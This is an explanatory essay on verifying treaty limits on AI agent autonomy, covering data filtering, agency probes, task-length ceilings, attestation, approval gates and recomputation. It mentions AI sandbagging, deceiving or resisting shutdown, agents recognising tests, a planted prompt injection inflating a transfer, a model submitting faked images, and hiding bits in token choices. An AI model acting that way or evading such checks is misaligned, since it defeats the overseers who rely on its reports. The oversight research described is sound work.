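O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep out precise knowledge, such as facts about a virus, which comes from a small share of documents, but that it works less well for general tendencies. They found that models other researchers had trained on data without toxic text didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

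The ability to act as an agent seems closer to these general tendencies than to facts about a virus. An agent has to break a task into steps, notice when one has failed and try something else. Repair manuals, detective novels, cookery blogs and computer code are full of examples. A filter that removed every account of someone pursuing a goal would leave little text to learn a language from. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Glarou and Jaggi tested this directly. O'Brien and colleagues' models only answered single questions and had no training as chatbots or agents.

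Companies usually build agents by starting with a model that has learned to predict text, then adding reinforcement learning on tasks. This is indirect evidence that a rule against agent training would be easy to get around. If agent training comes last, the rule still allows the expensive training before it, and anyone who has the model file can add the agent training later. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates suggest that more general training improves agents even without that last step.

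A scaffold alone adds less, as the early GPT-4 agents showed, but how much a missing skill matters depends on the job. An army might find such an agent useless for planning a campaign but good enough to match radar tracks against a list and send an order.

Cohen's exemption for imitators has a similar weakness. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that someone might retrain an imitator toward another goal and bring out abilities it had never shown, but was unsure how easy this would be. If it is easy, the exemption would let developers legally build nearly everything a banned agent needs.

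A ban on agent training would still hold back some users. A small company that downloads a model would need training environments, tasks with reliable scores, and engineers who know how to use them. A government with its own AI laboratory has all of these or can buy them, so in a military agreement the ban would probably delay a violation more than prevent it. The delay would be shorter if the developer had trained an agent and then taught it not to act. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found such changes to be mostly a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model and return quickly with more fine-tuning.

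### Useful systems the rule would forbid

Many harmless systems learn in the ways these rules would restrict. A program that learns Go from wins and losses plans ahead and is rewarded only after a long series of moves, so only the capability threshold would exempt it from a ban on long-term planning agents. A rule against rewarding finished tasks would also cover a model that learns mathematics from whether a proof checker accepts its proofs, even if the model only writes proofs.

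The commercial losses would be larger. Developers train coding agents by letting them work on software until the tests pass, and the most valuable agents complete jobs that take a person a day or more. A short limit on episode length would make those agents much harder to train. Cohen's sealed-room agent would be legal, but Cohen conceded that it couldn't interact with the economy at high speed, which is much of what companies want from agents.

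Cohen accepted that the ban would stop some systems that would have been safe, and doubted that anyone could soon define precisely which systems are dangerous, but argued that governments can't safely wait for such a definition. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is losing control of a superhuman system. It is harder to apply to an agreement on military decisions, where a state would compare the systems it gives up with the number of unsupervised decisions it prevents.

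Filtering training data does less damage to a model's other abilities when the filtered subject is narrow. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the models became somewhat worse at biology, the field closest to medicine, and barely changed on more distant subjects. Planning and persistence have no clear boundary, so filtering them out would damage far more of a model's abilities.

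In the armed forces, the rule would often ban systems that people supervise while allowing weapons that fire on their own. A logistics planning system may have been trained by reinforcement learning on episodes that simulate weeks of supply, so the rule would ban it even if an officer reviews every order it drafts. A gun turret can fire on its own using only a program that recognizes vehicles in camera images. An engineer can train that program on labeled photographs, without episodes, tools or rewards, and it never has to plan beyond the next shot.

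## Ceilings on measured agency and task length

A regulator could test finished AI systems and forbid any that score above a maximum, instead of restricting how developers train them. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Researchers have proposed measuring tendencies inside the model, or counting the actions an agent takes before a human steps in. A regulator could also use the length of the tasks an agent can complete, which is already a well-known measure of progress in AI.

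### Reading agency from inside a model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, object that existing tests of agents mix up agency with intelligence. An agent may finish a task because it is clever or because it keeps going without help, and the score doesn't show which. They count three properties as agency, and offer them as a starting point:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next, whatever the task calls for.
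- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal after a setback, changing its approach but not its aim.

Their way of measuring these relies on a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a score. In 2024, other researchers had used probes to find what a chatbot inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social status, and could change those inferences by altering the activations. Boddy and Joseph would adapt the method to agency:

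1. Researchers run the model through multi-step scenarios that involve each property and record its activations.
2. They train one probe to score the property and another to find the direction in which to push the activations to change it.
3. An operator picks a target between −1 and 1 for each property, on what the paper calls an "agency slider".
4. While the agent runs, software replaces the activations *h* in chosen layers with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the size of the push. It adjusts α until the first probe's score reaches the target.

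Boddy and Joseph expect this to be harder to fool than watching what an agent writes, since an agent might choose its words strategically. But their paper reports no experiment, and they acknowledge that the approach still needs validation.

Under their proposal, regulators would require tests before release, much like crash tests for cars, and set lower score limits for riskier uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that scored above a hard ceiling. They defend this ceiling as a precaution, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe from a runaway agent is intolerable and that governments already set fixed thresholds for emissions and nuclear material.

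A ceiling needs a scale that means the same thing in every model, and this one may not. Boddy and Joseph would define one unit of push as a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's score on a set of calibration examples. Two models with the same score are therefore at similar points in their own ranges, but those ranges could be very different. The slider is also a setting, as easy to change between inspections as a scaffold's approval step.

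"Independent operation", the property that sounds most relevant to military decisions, describes whether a model tends to request confirmation, not whether a human answers. An army could connect a model that requests confirmation before every order to a script that always replies "yes".

### Counting actions between human decisions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper by an IBM researcher, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own, regardless of the model's internals. It too reports no experiment.

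Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the risks of most existing language models fairly well, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in size and data. But thresholds such as 10²⁵ FLOP are arbitrary, and an agent that searches through possible plans gets much of its ability while it runs. Counting inference compute as well doesn't solve this, in Osogami's view. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute, and it is often unclear where one run ends, since agents can store results and reuse them later. Many people may also run the same agent separately, which raises the chance that one copy finds a disastrous shortcut. And an agent could use a lot of compute to find a good plan, fine-tune itself on the result, and from then on produce the plan in one step with little compute.

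The alternative extends the limit one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low existential risk, regulators treat sequences of *T* actions as low-risk and let agents take that many in a row. After *T* actions, the agent has to stop or consult a human. The count needs to include only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, not each token the agent writes. Agents that work together are treated as one network, and their actions are counted jointly. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate without knowing it.

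A developer would submit the list of actions the agent may take, the limit and how actions count toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would keep its own count and shut down at the limit. Osogami concedes that this can't stop malicious developers from exploiting loopholes, and would leave such cases to the courts.

The trials would provide weak evidence because they could cover only a tiny fraction of what an agent might do. An agent that chooses among 50 actions at each step has about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten actions. Osogami also shares Cohen's worry that an agent might recognize a test, and adds that it could wait until a set date to misbehave. Either would undermine the trials meant to justify a longer limit.

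A count of actions can understate what an agent does, because one action can start a script that runs a thousand commands. A limit on actions also favors skillful agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the fewest actions a task requires from the number an agent takes. It puts the minimum for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 at eight. A limit of 20 would stop an agent that needs 50 actions for this task but let a more skillful one finish.

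No limit on task length would prevent an order to fire, because the order is a single action, but the list of permitted actions might. Osogami would exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from the list. An army could likewise exclude "transmit an order to fire", so that only an officer could do it. This is much closer to the original autonomy cap than a limit on length is. However, it is a rule about permissions, and inspectors would have to check the list on the running system, which the next section discusses.

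### How METR measures task length

Whitfill and colleagues, discussed in the section on computation, tried to predict an agent's "time horizon". The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model can do it.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method METR used until this autumn:

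1. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers tried each task against the clock, typically about four times. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR lacked usable times and took an expert's value instead.
3. Each model tried each task several times without help (around eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). The time the model took didn't matter.
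4. METR fitted a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half, and it equals 2 to the power α/β. A horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model might take only 20 minutes.

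Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein explains in episode *47* of the AXRP podcast (2026). METR's latest update, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

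### An eight-hour ceiling

Suppose a treaty bans any model whose 50% time horizon is above eight hours, a typical working day. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, so the treaty would ban it. METR also published an 80% horizon for the same model, which was only 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two points fix the curve, and the curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

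| Success rate in the treaty | Time horizon | Under an eight-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes | Banned |
| 60% | 6 hours 44 minutes | Allowed |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes | Allowed |
| 90% | 14 minutes | Allowed |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 60% reverses the verdict. The right rate depends on the danger. Someone using an agent to break into computer networks can try again after each failure, so a rate well below 50% might be appropriate. A commander who needs an agent to work the first time cares about rates above 90%.

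ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at eight hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A model measured at 6.5 hours, which is legal, would rise to between 8.3 and 9.6 hours.

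The old task set was also running out of hard tasks at about this level. METR reports in its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. A much lower ceiling would have a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model at a 25-minute ceiling would have very little more real ability than one at a five-minute ceiling.

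The choice of tasks can matter more than all of this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on agents' work inside the company. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. If longer tasks are harder, the agents' 50% horizon on this work is below four hours, and the treaty would allow them. On METR's tasks, one of OpenAI's models has a horizon of about a week. Results also varied within OpenAI, where the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

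Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that for matching models at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. By the first ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR-style tasks would manage about 15 minutes on OpenAI's. The ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a broader index of AI ability instead of testing the models. Still, benchmarks probably overstate the length of real tasks that models can handle, because they favor tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier.

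Two states would have to agree on a set of tasks before either could breach a ceiling, and each would presumably push for tasks on which its own models did badly.

### The Remote Labor Index, scaffolds and budgets

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. An agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

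The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the October 2025 score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July round, the testers added a scaffold in which a second agent, acting as a demanding client, opens the files, checks them against the client's instructions and sends the work back with a list of faults. This repeats until the second agent accepts the work or the budget runs out. The testers allowed most models $50 per project but gave Fable 5 $150, because its tokens cost more. The 16.1% result is therefore specific to the model, scaffold and budget used.

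More money can buy more attempts as well as longer ones. If an agent succeeds at 30% of eight-hour tasks, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which would put the agent over the treaty's line. The real gain is smaller, since an agent that fails once is more likely to fail the same task again, and someone has to recognize which attempt worked. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. If so, a model could rank below another on a small budget and above it on a large one.

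A treaty could specify the scaffold and budget for the test, but the owner could later use a better scaffold and a bigger budget. Udinmwen reports that some researchers already run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. An army could spend that much on one task it cared about, but inspectors would struggle to spend it on each of several hundred test tasks. Fine-tuning after the test could raise the score further.

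The index also shows that a time horizon doesn't exist for every kind of work. The number of hours a freelancer spent on a project didn't predict whether agents would fail it. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a time horizon requires the success rate to fall steadily as tasks get longer, because otherwise the rate may never cross 50%, or may cross it several times. An agent that passed 41.3% of projects at every length would have no 50% horizon, and the eight-hour ceiling would never apply to it.

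Reliable scoring is also expensive. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model itself. A treaty that relied on AI reviewers could ban systems that were well under the limit.

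### What a score leaves out

A score measures what a system can do, not what it is allowed to do. The eight-hour ceiling would therefore fail in the same way as a ban on agent training. It would forbid a supply-planning system with a time horizon of a week, even if an officer approved every order. But a model with a one-hour horizon that fires at radar tracks without human approval would be permitted, because each of those decisions takes a trained person perhaps 20 seconds.

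A low score can be a reason for closer supervision. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them than on coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two earned 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Anyone who wants humans to make military decisions has at least as much reason to worry about a system that judges badly as about one that can work for a week, but the ceiling excludes only systems that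 can work that long.

Ceilings on task length fit the danger that Cohen and Aguirre had in mind better than compute caps do. A system that escaped human control would probably need to carry out long projects unaided, and testing it on long projects gives more direct evidence of that ability than counting the operations used in training. A small, efficiently trained model could be a very good agent and still stay under a compute cap, but a good test should show that it exceeds the ceiling on task length.

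### Tests that a developer wants to fail

Failure on a test is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. The scaffold may have been poor, the budget may have been too small, or the system may not have tried. A ceiling depends on this kind of evidence, because inspectors have to show that a model can't do more than the treaty permits.

A ceiling would also make developers want low scores, whereas they usually want high ones and help testers get them. A developer could train a model to do badly on tasks that resemble the inspectors', or hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, which the next section discusses. Keeping the tasks secret would make it harder to train a model to fail them. Inspectors could also fine-tune the model briefly before testing it, to restore any abilities that training had suppressed but not removed, though they would need access to the model's parameters.

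The model might hold back without anyone telling it to. Boddy and Joseph cite experiments in which AI systems deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and others in which systems deceived people or resisted shutdown. It is hard to know how much sandbagging lowers scores in routine testing, because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as a model without it. Boddy and Joseph's probes might help tell the two apart, if they work.

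Even some people who want an international halt to AI development doubt that tests are ready for this job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone, writes in its *Summary* that evaluation is still at an early stage and that in 2026 capabilities are outpacing testers' ability to measure them. METR's experience supports this. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and it wrote in the full title of its November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

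Boddy and Joseph defend testing on the grounds that nobody can assume agents are safe without it, so imperfect tests are better than none. MIRI thinks evaluation might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI progress, in which case the treaty would make its own tests more reliable. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10%, even when the horizons themselves changed a lot, presumably because many of the errors affect all models alike. A treaty could therefore name a reference model and ban anything that does better on the same tasks, which should be more stable than a limit in hours.

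METR also relies on more than test scores. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) ran its own tests, and Anthropic completed a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one demanding task and on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This process works when a company wants outsiders to understand its model, but inspectors examining a rival army's model would also have to check the questionnaire answers.

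## Proof of which model, tools and approval rules are running

A developer that wants a low test score can give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. Even if the two models are the same, a test doesn't show which tools the model can use in practice or whether anyone approves its actions. Inspectors need evidence from the running system to check those things.

An agent that pays a company's bills might be allowed to read invoices and draft payments, but not to send a payment until a finance officer has approved the draft with a digital signature. The officer has a secret key that turns a message, such as "pay Acme $1,250", into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the officer's key signed exactly that message. A short program between the agent and the bank, called the approval gate, holds the login for the bank account and sends a payment only if it finds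 a valid signature. An engineer could delete that check in a minute, and the payments arriving at the bank would look the same as before.

### From start-up to a signed report

Remote attestation can reveal the deletion. It needs a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor where software runs without the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the general procedure. For the payment agent, it would go roughly like this:

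1. The company publishes the gate's source code. An inspector reads it, builds the program and computes its hash, which is the expected measurement.
2. At start-up, the hardware hashes the gate as it loads into the protected area and stores the result.
3. The inspector sends a random number, so that the company can't answer with an old report.
4. The gate handles a payment request and hashes the request together with the result.
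5. The hardware puts the stored measurement, the random number and the hash from step 4 into a report, and signs it with a key that the company can't reach.
6. The inspector checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker or cloud company, that the measurement equals the expected one, and that the other hash fits the request and the result.

If an engineer has deleted the signature check, the program has a different hash and the comparison in step 6 fails. Restoring the check before the inspector's next visit doesn't hide the deletion, because each report describes the program that handled a particular request. A report from 9:00 doesn't prove what is running at 9:05, since the company could have shut the gate down and started a version without the check, so the inspector wants a report for every payment.

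The measurement also covers only what the hardware hashed. Suppose that after the gate starts, it reads a separate file containing the line "approval required: yes" and the list of public keys it accepts as officers' keys. An engineer can then change "yes" to "no" or alter the list without affecting the program's hash. These settings have to be part of the measured program, or the gate has to hash them and add the result to the report.

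### What to measure

The same method works for other parts of an agent, including the model's *weights* (another word for its parameters):

| What the system hashes | A change this would reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A different or fine-tuned model | How the model behaves |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | A deleted "always ask first" | Whether the model obeys |
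| Tool list | A second route to the bank | What a tool does when the agent uses it |
| Permission rules | A higher spending limit | Whether the rules cover every risky action |
| Approval gate and officers' public keys | A missing check or an extra key | Who holds the secret keys |

Hashing the weights lets inspectors check that the model in use is the one they tested, which would expose a developer who submitted a weaker model for testing. But a hash doesn't show whether the model needs approval to act. The system prompt is only slightly better evidence, because a model told to ask first may ignore the instruction. Withholding access is more reliable, since a model without the bank login can't pay anyone. For an autonomy cap, the tool list, the approval rules and the gate that enforces them matter most, and a company could prove those while keeping its model and prompts secret.

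Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail because developers might advertise a *guardrail*, software that checks an agent's messages and actions, and then not run it. In their system, a public program contains the guardrail and passes on everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware measures this program before the developer loads the private agent into it. Users get proof that the guardrail ran without learning anything about how the agent works.

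The team tested Proof-of-Guardrail on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using protected servers from Amazon. They altered a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. Running inside the protected area made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent. That is 18.5 times as much but still less than $1,700 a year, which a company might be willing to pay to protect its bank account.

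Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. The filter in their tests caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practice fooling it. Neither problem affects the payment gate much, since it checks a signature rather than judging what a text means. Their warning that the hardware doesn't measure the agent does apply to the gate. If the surrounding program has a security flaw, the agent might run commands inside the protected area and bypass the gate. They suggest letting developers load only text prompts there, not their own code.

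### Enforcing and recording the rules

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that measures much more of the system. Omega runs many agents on one protected virtual machine and the model on a graphics chip with similar protection. At start-up, the hardware measures a small monitoring program, which then checks each further layer of software against a reference value. If a value is wrong, start-up stops. The report the user receives covers the model, any fine-tuned additions to it, the agent's code, the rules, the request and the result.

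Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can keep these measurements and add only new ones, which takes about 0.2 seconds for a request and its result.

Omega's rules apply whenever an agent calls a tool or contacts another agent. Separate software enforces them, so the agent can't edit them or argue its way past them. A rule can list the allowed tools, restrict what the agent sends to them, limit how often it uses a tool, or require the user's permission.

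One of Omega's tests is close to the payment example. A user asks the agent to transfer $125, but the text the agent reads contains a planted instruction to add 1,000 to any transfer. Without rules, this attack worked every time. With a rule that the user must permit each transfer, Bodea and colleagues report a 0% success rate, but note that this depends on the user's confirmation. The rule only ensures that a person sees the request for $1,125, and that person still has to notice that the amount should be $125.

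Four other kinds of attack, such as emailing secret files to a stranger or buying an item twice, succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without rules and never with them. A program could enforce those rules without a human, by checking a list of permitted addresses or counting purchases. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a request needed.

Bodea and colleagues' Omega also logs every tool call and every decision to allow or refuse one, in a form that makes later changes detectable. Because the log includes refusals, it could show how selective an approver is, unlike Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records.

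The Omega prototype lacked the hardware barrier that the design relies on to keep agents away from the software enforcing the rules, and the team ran its tests without the verified start-up. They estimated from a separate measurement that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to running time. They also assume that software that passed its measurement keeps behaving as it should, so Omega does not defend against an intruder who takes over the gate after start-up.

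### When the model belongs to someone else

Many companies don't have the weights of the model their agent uses and instead send prompts to a provider such as OpenAI. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 this way. Their signed report shows which provider the program contacted, but users have to trust the provider to run the model it advertises.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose an identity document for each agent that lists its parts and the kind of proof available for each. For a model run by another company, the proof can be a notarized transcript, which shows that an answer came from the provider's server over an encrypted connection. A call with such a proof typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The team used the method for a trading agent, so that each of its decisions comes with proof of its origin.

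They want to show that an agent acted without interference from the people who host it, because some developers have impersonated their own agents to make money. An autonomy cap has the opposite aim, but the same evidence can serve either purpose because it shows where a decision came from.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that whoever hosts an agent can delay or suppress its outputs, or show only the ones they like. The payment company could, for example, run one agent behind a gate and another without one, and send inspectors only the first agent's reports, all of them genuine. To catch this, inspectors would have to start from the bank statement and ask for a report on every payment.

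### Evidence at the point of payment

The bank could also demand the evidence before it pays. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes this approach, modeled on how institutions treat doctors and financial officers. A pharmacist asks for a valid prescription but doesn't monitor the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an agent could plan freely but would have no power to carry out certain actions itself.

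The scheme would work like this for the payment agent. The agent asks a separate service, the hub, to pay Acme $1,250. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one payment and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent collects a signed approval from the finance officer, a signed statement from the purchasing system that the invoice is genuine and unpaid, and another from the supplier register that the account number is Acme's. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another payment or save it for later. The hub then checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and makes the payment, or refuses if anything is missing.

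With this approach, the inspector no longer needs to know which model is running, on which machine, or how many copies there are, which is a big advantage over attesting the agent. An unknown copy in another building can't pay Acme either, because it can access the account only through the hub.

The protection covers only the actions that someone thought to list. If the company has an account at a second bank that doesn't use the hub, the agent can pay from there. Salfeld-Nebgen also points out that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, and that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each look legitimate. It might turn a fraudulent $50,000 transfer into 20 invoices of $2,500, for example, and an officer might approve them one by one. Collecting several signatures takes time, so the method suits rare and serious actions better than routine ones.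 Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working demonstration but no measurements of its speed or reliability.

Whether the scheme would work for a military agreement depends on who controls the last step. A bank is independent of its customer and has its own reasons to refuse a payment without evidence, but an army owns the agent, the hub and the weapon, so it could bypass the hub by connecting the agent directly to the weapon. A treaty could require an independent device on each weapon that blocks any order without a valid signature, but this would go well beyond Gubrud and Altmann's boxes, which only record what happened. An army seems unlikely to go to war with equipment that a foreign organization's device could stop from firing.

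### Running the model again

Attestation depends on hardware made by a chip company and held by the inspected party, so a design flaw, a stolen key or government pressure on the manufacturer could lead to false reports. Recomputation relies less on that hardware because inspectors run the same model on their own machines with a recorded prompt and check whether they get the recorded answer.

That is hard because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A model gives each possible next token a score, and software then picks one partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, the scores can vary slightly, because chips round after each addition and don't always add numbers in the same order. In one test, a model run 1,000 times on the same prompt with the randomness off gave 80 different answers.

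Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, who cite that test, remove most of the uncertainty by having both sides use the same *seed*, the number from which software generates its random numbers. For each possible token *i*, the software adds a random number *g* to the model's score *ℓ*:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

*T* is a setting that controls how much randomness to allow. The token with the highest total *z* becomes the next word of the answer. With the same model and seed, inspectors should get nearly the same totals as the company. They subtract the total of the token the company reported from the highest total they found, and this difference is the DiFR score. Here is an invented case:

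| Token | Model's score | Random part | Total | DiFR score if the company reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hold" | 5.20 | 0.31 | 5.51 | 0 |
| "pay" | 4.10 | 1.40 | 5.50 | 0.01 |
| "refund" | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 3.31 |

Inspectors would have picked "hold". If the company's record has "pay", a rounding difference could easily explain the mismatch. If the record has "refund", the company probably used a different model, prompt or seed, or somebody changed the text. One token is rarely enough to tell, so inspectors average the scores over many tokens and compare that average with the average from honest runs.

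In experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method was best at catching large changes. With 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the model's parameters to four bits each to save money. It was less reliable at detecting a small change to *T* when the honest runs came from two different types of chip. The method adds no work for the company. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because inspectors already have the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

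Some earlier methods compared fingerprints of the model's internal activations. Karvonen and colleagues show why these are weaker evidence of where a text came from. The payment company could type an instruction by hand, run it through the model afterward and record valid fingerprints. A typed instruction would probably fail the seed test, because its words would seldom have had the highest totals. The seed has to be fixed in advance, or the company could keep trying seeds until one produced the payment it wanted.

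If recomputing a draft produces a match, that shows which model wrote it, but not whether an officer approved it. Recomputation can also help detect changes made after drafting. If the model drafted $1,250 and the bank received $1,200, something changed the amount in between, though the comparison can't show whether it was a person or another program.

### Matching every bit

The remaining 2% of tokens could be abused to hide information. If about 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could each plausibly have been either of two words, someone who controls those choices can encode 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million options. An answer that appears to be about spare parts could then identify a target from a long list.

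Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this leeway is mostly unnecessary because the rounding isn't random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the work was divided among chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes while a model is in service, so a company would have to record one extra whole number for each step of the model.

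The one real source of randomness was a routine in some compressed models that added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. Switching to a different routine fixed this.

Inspectors may not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of the results from several types of NVIDIA chip. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, but one covered a full pass through the model. These tests go further than the matrix multiplications that Badash and colleagues reproduced. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not yet tried to make it fast.

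Exact matching might also expose some hidden work on the same chips. If the company adds an unreported request to a batch, the batch size changes, which can change the rounding in all the other answers. But for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the results of reading the prompt no longer depended on batch size, so an extra request would leave no trace at that stage. It would be more likely to show up while the model was writing its answer.

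### Checking a rival's model without seeing it

To rerun a model, inspectors need its weights, the full prompt and the seed. Few companies would hand these to an outsider, and no army would give them to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that two rival states would build, maintain and guard together, and whose contents neither could read.

Each state's own data centers would routinely send out only hashes of their models, code, prompts and outputs. When the other state picks a sample to check, the originals would go to the joint center in encrypted form. Computers there would confirm that the originals match the earlier hashes, rerun the work, apply any secret tests and release only the verdict. As with training runs, a few hundred random checks could be enough. The hashes could come from chips that support attestation or from devices on the network cables that hash whatever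 passes through. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to develop and install, compared with years for new functions inside chips.

Both states would have to trust the code that does the checking. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated a way for parties to inspect such code together. But Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for the joint center as research still to be done, and say that no civilian AI data center is currently thought safe from a serious attack by a capable state. A center that held samples of both sides' best models would be an obvious target.

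Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a sealed checking room inside each inspected data center, so that the weights don't have to be moved. The room holds three separate sets of computers, one belonging to the inspected state, one to the inspecting state and one to a third party. All three repeat the sampled work, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Cankaya considers it close to impossible for rivals to agree on a complex chip that both can trust, so the design requires each side to trust only its own. The fast machines that do the heavy computing are not given the company's claimed answer, so a compromised machine can't simply repeat it.

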